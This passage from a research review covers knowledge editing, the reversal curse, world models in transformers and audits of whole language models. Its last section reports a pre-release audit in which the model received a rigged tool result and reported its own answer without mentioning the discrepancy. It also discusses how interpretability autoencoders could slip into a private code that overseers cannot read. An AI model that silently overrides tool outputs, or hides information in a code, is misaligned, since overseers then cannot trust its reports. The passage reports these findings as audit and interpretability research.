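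In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) use overlap to predict an edit's side effects before making it. Their measure, CLaRE, takes each fact's hidden state at the end of the subject's name, in the last of the layers thought to matter most for recall. It then calculates the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

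They compared this overlap with the size of the side effect for 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, under five editing methods. The rank correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. For GradSim, an earlier measure from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) that compares the two facts' gradients, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.69.

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts, which form about 65 million pairs. CLaRE needs only one stored vector per fact to rank all the pairs. An auditor could then test the few hundred facts most at risk from a particular edit, including facts on unrelated subjects that they would not otherwise think to check.

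The correlations probably overstate how well this would work on a random set of facts, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of side effects. CLaRE also predicts how much the model's output will change, not whether the answer will become wrong. A hidden state at the end of a name depends only on the text up to that point, so "Clara Voss was born in" and "Clara Voss has a brother called" give identical vectors there. CLaRE therefore can't separate the facts about Clara that should change with the edit from those that should stay the same.

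### Facts that work in one direction

The table's question about Paul's sister is also hard because of the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023 as a model learning "A is B" but not "B is A". ROME edits have the same limitation. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, and changing both takes two edits.

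*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always give a valid question. If Ruth is Clara's mother, then Clara is Ruth's child, and a model that has learned the first fact should be able to give the second. But "Clara is a mayor" doesn't imply that a given mayor is Clara, so a model that doesn't reverse that statement hasn't made a mistake.

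The cause seems to be the order of the words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used a controlled set of facts to test whether models fail to reverse facts because they don't understand inverse relations or because they learn a fact only in the order they read it. The results favour the second explanation. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

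Researchers can reduce the reversal curse, but ordinary left-to-right training on facts stated in only one order still produces it. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one, are less prone to it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for left-to-right models.

For an auditor, the reversal curse means that a correct answer in one direction is poor evidence about the other. Training on both orders improves the answers, but the model could still be storing two separate entries, and an edit to one might leave the other unchanged. Networks trained on the larger path-star graphs of Noroozizadeh and colleagues also needed every edge in both directions, but they still learned a geometry, so learning facts in one direction at a time doesn't rule out structure later.

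### Was the structure missing, or did the edit miss it?

If an edit doesn't spread, perhaps the model never connected the facts. Or perhaps it did, and the edit changed the answer somewhere else.

The results from GPT-J make the second explanation plausible, since ROME can override a fact in a layer where tracing doesn't find it. That explanation would also account for the score of zero on questions that don't name the edited subject. ChainEdit's models rated the rules as true and often had the intermediate facts, yet they rarely applied the rules to an edited fact. When the new fact was in the prompt, Qwen combined it with what it had already learned in most cases. So the models can do the reasoning, but the edits don't seem to trigger it.

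But success when a fact is in the prompt shows only that a model can combine a fact it is reading with one it has stored. The stored facts could still be separate entries. The same failures occur in models that nobody has edited. The reversal curse arises in ordinary training, and the models that Karmim and colleagues trained on invented biographies almost never combined two facts about people for whom they had seen no combined examples. The narrowness of ROME cannot fully explain the failures either, because further training on the new text could change every weight in Qwen, and accuracy on the two-step questions still rose only from 8 to 12 percent.

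Redundancy probably explains much of this too. Training text about the United States names the first lady as well as the president, so a model can store both facts even if it could work out one from the other. Changing the president then leaves the stored first lady in place. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay without experiments, argues in a related discussion of forgetting that networks hold knowledge in many places, so a single update rarely removes every way of producing an old answer.

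Separate or duplicated storage seems the better explanation for most ordinary facts, with bypassing as an added problem for edits to a few layers. Failed propagation can't settle the fourth premise, that models store knowledge in a structured way, because a model might have a structure that none of these edits reach. But it counts against relying on the third premise here, because an auditor could know that a rule is true, and that the model rates it as true, and still be unable to predict the edited model's answers.

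### When nobody can say what should follow

An edit often doesn't determine a single correct set of consequences, though all of these scores assume it does. Dong and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes two people siblings when the model has different fathers for them. The rule that siblings share a father requires a change, but it doesn't determine which father to change, since either person's father might have adopted the other person. Their system can record both options, but someone still has to choose between them.

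ChainEdit's rule about mothers has the same problem. If someone corrects a mistake about who Alice's father is, her mother normally stays the same, but the rule would replace her mother with the new father's wife. A model that kept the old mother would fail a test based on this rule, even though its answer would be more sensible.

The consequences of a deliberately false edit are even harder to define, because they can't be checked against the real world. If the Space Needle is in Paris, someone may have moved it from Seattle, or it may have been built in Paris, in which case Seattle never had it. Engineers often use such edits anyway because a model is unlikely to give the false answer before the edit, which makes success easy to measure.

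Some of the failures are still errors despite this objection. The identities of Paul's sister and of the brother of the mayor of Arden follow from the edit on any reasonable reading, and AlphaEdit scored 0.210 and 0.000 respectively on those kinds of question. But the objection does mean that an auditor has to write down what should and shouldn't change before making the edit. That is much easier when a few relations determine every fact in the set, as they do for entities arranged in a ring.

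## Editing a model whose knowledge forms a ring

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) invented a set of facts determined by a few orderings, so they knew which facts were related. They trained a small transformer on these facts and edited them one at a time. The model had learned the structure well, but most of the false facts they inserted severely damaged its knowledge, including knowledge unrelated to the edit.

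The researchers arranged 2,048 numbered entities in three separate random rings, each containing all of the entities. Each ring has eight relations, for the neighbours one, two, three and four steps away in either direction. That makes 24 relations and 24 × 2,048 = 49,152 facts. The 6,144 facts about which entity comes next clockwise determine the order of all three rings, so anyone who knows them can work out the other 43,008.

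The transformer has two layers, and its hidden states contain only 24 numbers. Its training text consisted of walks around the rings, in which an entity and one or two relations lead to the next entity. Some facts imply each other, such as "B is one step clockwise from A" and "A is one step anticlockwise from B", and the researchers often left one of each such pair out of the training data. The model got 94 to 99 percent of these missing facts right, depending on the ring, which matches its accuracy on facts it had seen. It also got 79 to 94 percent right on pairs of relations it had never seen combined.

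The hidden states reflect the structure too. When Nishi and colleagues plotted them for any one relation, the entities formed a ring in the right order. The rings appeared at the relation's position, not the entity's, presumably because the relation determines which ring the question is about.

### What has to change when one entity moves

Suppose a ring has six entities, A to F, in clockwise order. Someone edits the fact that B comes right after A, so that C comes right after A instead. If nothing else changes, the facts no longer describe a consistent ring. C now comes right after both A and B, and B comes right after nothing. C is also both one step and two steps from A.

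Swapping B and C would make the ring consistent again:

| Start | One step, before | One step, after | Two steps, before | Two steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | C | B |
| B | C | D | D | E |
| C | D | B | E | D |
| D | E | E | F | F |
| E | F | F | A | A |
| F | A | A | B | C |

Seven of these twelve answers change, and so do seven of the twelve anticlockwise ones. The edit therefore requires 13 further changes, and the other ten facts should stay the same.

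The swap is one solution, but B could also go between D and E, E and F, or F and A. Even with a structure this simple, whoever inserts a false fact has to decide where the displaced entity goes. Correcting a mistake is easier, because the true ring determines where each entity goes.

In the larger rings, only a tiny share of the facts would need to change. If the edited fact is about the next entity, moving one entity is always enough to make the ring consistent. For the edits that Nishi and colleagues tried, this would change 30 to 48 of the ring's 16,384 facts, and none in the other two rings. A perfect edit would lower the model's accuracy on the original facts by less than 0.3 percentage points.

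### What the edits did

Nishi and colleagues mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP matrix. In each edit, the fact to change came from one ring, and the facts that the method should try to preserve came from a second. The edit did not use the third ring, so they could check it for side effects. They rotated the rings through these roles.

They defined the distance of an edit as the number of steps on the ring between the old answer and the new one. Changing B to C in the example has a distance of 1. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after inserting a single false fact:

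| Test | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, edited ring | 1.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Recall, preserved ring | 1.9 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Recall, test ring | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Reverse facts, edited ring | 1.4 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Combined relations, edited ring | 5.3 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 |

The rings in the hidden states broke up too, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They measure it by

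*R* = ‖*D*\* − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖

where *D* lists the distances between every pair of entities before the edit, *D*\* lists them afterwards, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the edited ring, *R* was about 12 times as large at distance 2 as at distance 1, and about 15 times as large at distance 4. Even correcting something the model had got wrong cost about 22 points of recall on all three rings. Among these corrections, *R* accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy.

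So an auditor who knows the ring can tell in advance that one false fact will do far more harm than another. But nearly all of the increase in harm comes between distances 1 and 2, so this is closer to a threshold than a steady relationship. Distance also doesn't predict where the harm will occur. The other two rings lost almost exactly as much recall as the edited ring, which should have suffered most if the damage had spread along it.

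The ROME formula suggests a simpler explanation. If entities far apart on the ring have very different vectors, a distant answer requires a larger change to the MLP's output. That change affects every subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's, whichever ring the question is about. With 2,048 entities and so few numbers per hidden state, much overlap seems hard to avoid. Nishi and colleagues also blame the way models compress unrelated facts into the same weights. They consider their results compelling evidence that shattering causes the loss of accuracy, though not a formal proof.

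An auditor could detect a broken ring by comparing the hidden states before and after an edit, without an answer key for the 49,152 facts. But *R* measures any movement, so it would also be above zero after a perfect swap of B and C. The auditor would still have to compare the new arrangement with the intended one.

This result is mixed evidence for the third premise, that a checked rule predicts untested answers. Before the edit, the rule predicted the model's answers well. After the edit, someone who knew both the old ring and the change made to it would have predicted most of the answers incorrectly.

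### Months, countries and cities

Nishi and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models trained on ordinary text. They edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to give wrong answers about months, for example that eight months after January comes August (distance 1 from the correct answer, September), July (2) or June (3). For each distance they made 36 edits with MEMIT, four at a time. As the distance grew, the circle of months in the model's hidden states became more distorted, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark, gradually fell. The circle also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, but they couldn't run the benchmark on that model because its developers hadn't trained it to follow instructions.

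This shows that the pattern isn't limited to one tiny transformer, but not that the broken circle caused the lower scores, since larger changes to the weights could have caused both. The distorted circle might also be a result of the changed answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model that answers such questions by ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues found that a circle of answers appears at the final position only several layers after the sum does.

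The test on countries and cities is weaker. Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 large European cities to another country. They expected countries and their cities to form a tree in the hidden states but found no recognisable one, so they used distances between the vectors instead. They compared moving each city to the nearest wrong country with moving it to the farthest. The farther move caused only about 15 percent more distortion on average.

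### Is the editing method at fault?

Meng and colleagues designed ROME for lookup storage, so perhaps it's no surprise that it does badly on a ring. Nishi and colleagues repeated their experiments with three later methods, including PMET, another descendant of ROME. The table gives the recall lost on the test ring, in percentage points:

| Method | Correcting a mistake | False fact, distance 1 | False fact, distance 2 | False fact, distance 4 |
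|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

For corrections, a different method would have avoided most of ROME's damage. This is encouraging, because people usually edit a deployed model to correct it. But all four methods did severe damage when the new fact was false and more than one step away. All four treat the MLP as a table, so we can't tell from this comparison what a different kind of method would do.

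The best evidence that structure can help an edit comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained transformers on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, they left out who the father and mother were, which a model could still infer from the other relations. Every model failed to infer the missing parents when trained with little weight decay. With more weight decay, some models became nearly perfect while others still failed, so training again produced structure only some of the time.

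The successful models had what Kim and colleagues call a bilinear structure. For each relation, a matrix *M* scores a pair of people by *s*ᵀ*Mo*, where *s* and *o* are their hidden states. Lookup storage can use the same formula, but the matrices fitted to 125 families also worked on 125 others, so they must have captured something general. They could also be reversed and combined like the relations themselves. Swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave a matrix that worked for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

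Kim and colleagues then changed who a woman's husband was by briefly training one MLP layer on the new fact. The edit itself almost always worked, with or without the structure. In models with the structure, the new husband usually also became the father of her children, and fewer unrelated facts changed. In models without it, the consequences almost never followed. The matrices' fit to a model explained 94 percent of the variation in how well its edits spread.

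This is a counterexample to the idea that structure makes correction harder. But the edit is easier than moving an entity along a ring, which gives several others new neighbours. The new husband takes the old one's place, so the family tree keeps its shape. Kim and colleagues don't know whether large language models contain such structures, but they think an editing method could destroy one that exists.

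### Editing around the structure or along it

Several recent methods consider the geometry of a model's vectors, mostly to protect it. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEDIT, which finds the directions in which an MLP's keys vary most and confines edits to the remaining directions, on the assumption that the high-variation directions hold most of what the model has learned. GEDIT stayed accurate over 10,000 successive edits, while each competing method collapsed or got much worse in at least one setting.

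*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit as moving one region of the geometry while everything else stays in place. After 500 edits to longer passages of text, the model was within 1 to 2 percent of its original score on most general tests. But this is the wrong aim for a ring, where changing one fact should change others. In the six-entity example, 13 other facts should change, and a perfect edit of this kind would leave them all at their old values unless the editor listed them.

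Researchers have moved a model's answers along a ring, but only by changing hidden states while the model runs. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a curve through the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the hidden state along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any single day. This is good evidence that the curve is the right path for steering the model between days. However, the method doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the intervention does.

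The path may also have gaps. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made similar changes in an early layer, where the model represents the day it has read rather than the answer it is about to give. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. They looked for anything the model represents between two days, such as the time of day or uncertainty about which day it is, and found nothing. The weekdays seem to be seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If other rings are similar, an editor can't count on adding an entity halfway between two others, because the model may not use that position.

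Another option is to leave the weights alone and store new facts outside the model. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared weight edits with a simple system that adds the relevant stored facts to the prompt. After a series of edits to a reasoning model, this system got 45 percent of questions about consequences right, while the best weight-editing method got 8 percent. They argue that weight edits fail because even a small change can overwhelm directions in which the hidden states normally vary very little. Their measurements support this for ROME and MEMIT but not for AlphaEdit, so it can't be the whole explanation.

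Nobody appears to have published a weight-editing method that takes a known ring, moves one entity and updates all the facts that depend on its position. The closest method is probably Huang and colleagues' JNO, which needs a list of the consequences in advance. A short program could produce that list for a ring, so the experiment would be easy to set up. Close neighbours might still be a problem, because Huang and colleagues found that edits did more damage where the facts they were meant to preserve were packed closely together.

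## Street maps and planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the right structure

Nishi and colleagues could see the rings inside their transformer before they edited it. Studies of street maps and planetary orbits show that an auditor who has only test results can't safely conclude from accurate predictions on new inputs that a model has learned the structure underlying the data. Later work on the same two tasks suggests that bad answers aren't reliable evidence that the structure is missing, either.

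### A street map from taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. A world model is a model's internal picture of its environment. Each ride gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "southwest". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with noise added to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

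All three looked excellent on the usual test because the turn they rated most likely was legal almost every time. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is using a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

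They therefore used two measures that look further ahead:

- **Compression.** Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both routes. The score is roughly the share of cases in which it does.
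- **Distinction.** If two taxis are at different corners, some sequence of turns must be legal for one but not the other, though the difference may appear only after several turns. The score is the share of these sequences that the model accepts from the right corner only.

A model counts as accepting a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1 percent. Vafa and colleagues also tested detours, in which they replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones:

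| Training rides | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first model found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But replacing one turn in a hundred reduced the share of its routes that were valid to 69 percent.

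The random-walk model did much better, so Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map its routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the model did not have a good map with occasional random errors.

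### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found the street map inside the random-walk model. They could tell from the hidden state whether the taxi was at a given intersection, with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They could also read which intersection came next for 89 percent of the legal moves they tested.

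The model uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the hidden state to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination, the model chose the right move from the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases. When they used the vectors of random intersections instead, the model chose that move in 8 percent.

The model makes errors because its internal representation of the taxi's location becomes unreliable. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of the hidden state, so they overlap. On long trips, the signal for the true location weakens, and the vector for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. Conditions are worst 60 or more moves into a trip with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 0.1 percent of those in training and 5.4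 percent of those in the map test.

Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. This explains how the control with random errors could mislead. It ruled out only random slips, but a driver with a perfect map can still make systematic errors by getting lost in particular circumstances.

The compression measure has a related flaw. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the hidden states gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The measure therefore reflected difficulties later in the ride, not a failure to recognise that two routes had met.

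The original verdict holds up much better for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 percent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17 percent in the noisy one. Perhaps these models store positions in a form the method misses. Size doesn't explain the gap between the noisy model and the random-walk model, because they are the same size. When there are no detours, the shortest-route and random-walk models both produce valid routes 99 percent of the time, but only the random-walk model has a map that anyone can find. This is probably the clearest evidence that an auditor can't infer structure from a high score.

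The models without a good map still have a useful signal for the direction of the destination. On familiar kinds of trips, this signal and some local knowledge of legal turns may be enough. An auditor who only needs to know whether the model finds shortest routes in normal traffic could reasonably decide not to investigate further.

### Does more training or a larger model fix it?

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85 percent of the time with 75 percent detours. The model size may also have differed from the original, so the extra training might not account for all of the improvement. Also training the transformer to predict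 its own next hidden state raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95 percent.

Beckmann and colleagues found that one random-walk model learned which moves were legal and which way the destination lay before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. An auditor who tested it halfway through training could have found good local answers but only a rough map.

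The evidence that larger models learn better maps is weaker. Beckmann and colleagues found that a model trained on random walks with much narrower hidden states had a similarly good map and lost its place less often than the large one. The choice of training rides mattered most. Random walks reach awkward places from many directions, while a model trained on shortest routes gains little from learning streets that those routes never use.

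### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

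Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive-bias probe to find out what the model had learned. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. A model that has learned the state of a system, such as the positions, velocities and masses of its planets, should need few examples to learn new tasks that depend only on that state.

Their simplest test case is a counter that moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, so the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

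1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model briefly on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
3. Ask it to label other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

An individual answer to step 3 need not be right, because the examples may not cover every position. But over many repetitions, sequences that end in the same position should get the same label, and sequences that end in different positions should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues score each tendency from 0, for a model whose answers are uninformative, to 1. The transformer's preferred next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 on the first tendency and 0.68 on the second.

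A transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the model more likely to use the board in new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the board itself, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as the task required.

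The orbit model did badly on the probe too. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for similar states. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to output the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fitted its answers. The result should have been Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. Instead, five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was feasible.

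### Ellipses instead of forces

A probe that retrains a model also changes it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this objection, stating in its subtitle that "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics". The force results therefore show only that the model did not readily apply Newton's law to a new task. That is what matters to someone who wants to reuse the model, but the results can't rule out that it represented something like a force before retraining.

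In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins therefore started with unrelated embeddings, and the model had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a model that represents distance poorly can hardly work out a force that depends on it. In smaller experiments, larger embeddings helped very little, which is more evidence against relying on size.

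Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training, so that the model learned to recover from small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the model can fit an ellipse to the past and continue the curve. With only two positions, it can't. The next position is then roughly

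*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

where Δ*t* is the time between observations and *a* is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue in a straight line, so a model that predicts the bend accurately must compute something equivalent to *a*. In this case good predictions do imply the structure, because the design of the model has removed the other ways of making them.

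The model with the long history predicted orbits better, because ellipses are less sensitive to noise. An auditor who chose by accuracy would pick this Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. That would be the right choice for forecasting one planet around one sun, but not if a second star might pass by, since the planet would no longer follow an ellipse. Whether a model has the right structure therefore depends on which questions people will ask it.

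These results rest on linear probes, so the models may not use what the probes read. Liu and colleagues also simplified the original simulation.

### Two ways to draw a skull

A network can also get every possible answer right and still lack the structure, as Sheppard and colleagues showed with two butterfly networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) had earlier made the same comparison using two networks with the same architecture that draw a skull. One had evolved to draw it, and the other learned to copy it through conventional training.

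Kumar and colleagues call a representation *unified* if the network stores a regularity once and reuses it, and *fractured* if the network stores several disconnected versions of it. A representation is *factored* if independent features stay separate, and *entangled* if they interfere with each other. The researchers compare a fractured, entangled network to spaghetti code, which is full of copied passages and special cases.

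As with the butterfly, only the evolved network builds both halves of the nearly symmetric skull from the same parts. Changing one weight in that network changes the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the conventional network, changing any single weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

Both faults would make a model harder to audit. An auditor who verifies one version of a fractured rule still has to check the others, and correcting one entangled feature can damage another. Failed knowledge edits show similar problems, although other explanations also fit.

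Kumar and colleagues have only suggestive evidence that language models' internal representations are fractured. In three tries each, GPT-3 always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and always got chickens, ducks and geese wrong. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They concede that GPT-4 may have unified its counting, perhaps with the help of more data, but it may also have just learned more special cases. We can't tell which from its answers, and such mistakes will become rarer as models improve.

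*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is evidence against the pessimistic view, at least for the second pair of terms. It found that transformers trained on artificial data made from independent parts learned to represent those parts separately. In one experiment, the data had five parts with three states each. Representing all 3⁵ = 243 combinations jointly takes 242 dimensions, while representing the parts separately takes 2 each, or 10 in total. But real text rarely comes from parts that are so independent.

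Orderly internals seem to help a network generalise. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and trained the first to be easy to compress. On division modulo 97, this cut the training needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12, compared with weight decay alone. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that such networks are also less likely to lose old skills as they learn new ones. But accurate output doesn't show that a network's internals are orderly, since the conventionally trained network reproduces the skull perfectly without orderly internals.

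### What good performance does imply

The best argument for inferring structure from behaviour is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It concerns agents, systems that choose actions in order to reach goals. Suppose that an agent can handle every goal made of up to *n* steps, and that its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. Then someone who sees only its choices can work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

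√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *n* is 101, δ is 0.1 and *P* is 0.5, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. The agent repeatedly chooses between pairs of incompatible goals. Each choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and together the choices narrow down the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole environment, though random choices make the estimate less accurate.

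Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that perfectly achieves goals one step ahead need not contain any such information. This fits the taxi models, whose next turns were nearly always legal whether or not the models had a map. For an auditor, a modest score on long, varied tasks can therefore be better evidence of it than a perfect score on single steps.

But the theorem is about what information the agent has, not how the agent stores it. A huge lookup table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, and an auditor would have to check its entries one by one.

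So test performance alone supports an estimate of how often a model will be right on similar questions. If the tests include detours, long trips and new tasks, the estimate covers more, and the auditor can also infer that the model has much of the relevant information. To claim that the model has a structure worth checking in place of its answers, someone has to look inside and show several further things:

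- The structure covers the whole domain. A probe found the taxi's position in 91 percent of test examples for the shortest-route model, yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read few of its intersections.
- Changing the structure changes the answers as predicted, and changes of the same size elsewhere do not. Without such a control, the finding may be an artefact of the tool.
- Rival structures don't explain the results equally well. A model that predicts orbits could be using forces or ellipses, just as one that adds on a circle could be using either of two methods.
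- The model keeps using the structure under the conditions where people will rely on it.

Beckmann and colleagues come close to meeting all of these for the random-walk model. They had full access to its weights and a complete map of Manhattan to compare it with. They also found where the last one fails. The model's map is nearly perfect, but 8.5 percent of its rides in the map test included an illegal turn, so an auditor who had certified the map would still need to test the model's rides.

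## Audits of whole language models

Beckmann and colleagues could compare the taxi model's map with the real Manhattan, but nobody has an equivalent map of everything a commercial language model should have learned. Auditors of such models usually read hidden states while the model runs, search its training data, or question it, without first working out how the weights store knowledge. These audits have found real problems, so a useful audit doesn't require structured storage. But they mostly find what some input has brought out, which leaves open what else the model has stored.

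### Turning hidden states into text

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a method for describing hidden states in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it in May. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under audit, and works as follows:

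1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record one hidden state, often from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives this vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and teaches the reconstructor to get closer to the original.

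They measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average hidden state. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable English from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each text. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

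Like relation decoders, natural language autoencoders need regular hidden states, but they don't need structured storage in the weights. If every hidden state were an arbitrary code, a verbaliser trained on some of them would be useless on the rest. But a model could look up each fact in a table and still write the results into its hidden states in a consistent format, which is roughly what the Google DeepMind team found for athletes.

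### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

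This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The result is strong because the evidence for the cause no longer depends on the descriptions.

In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much features inside a model contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

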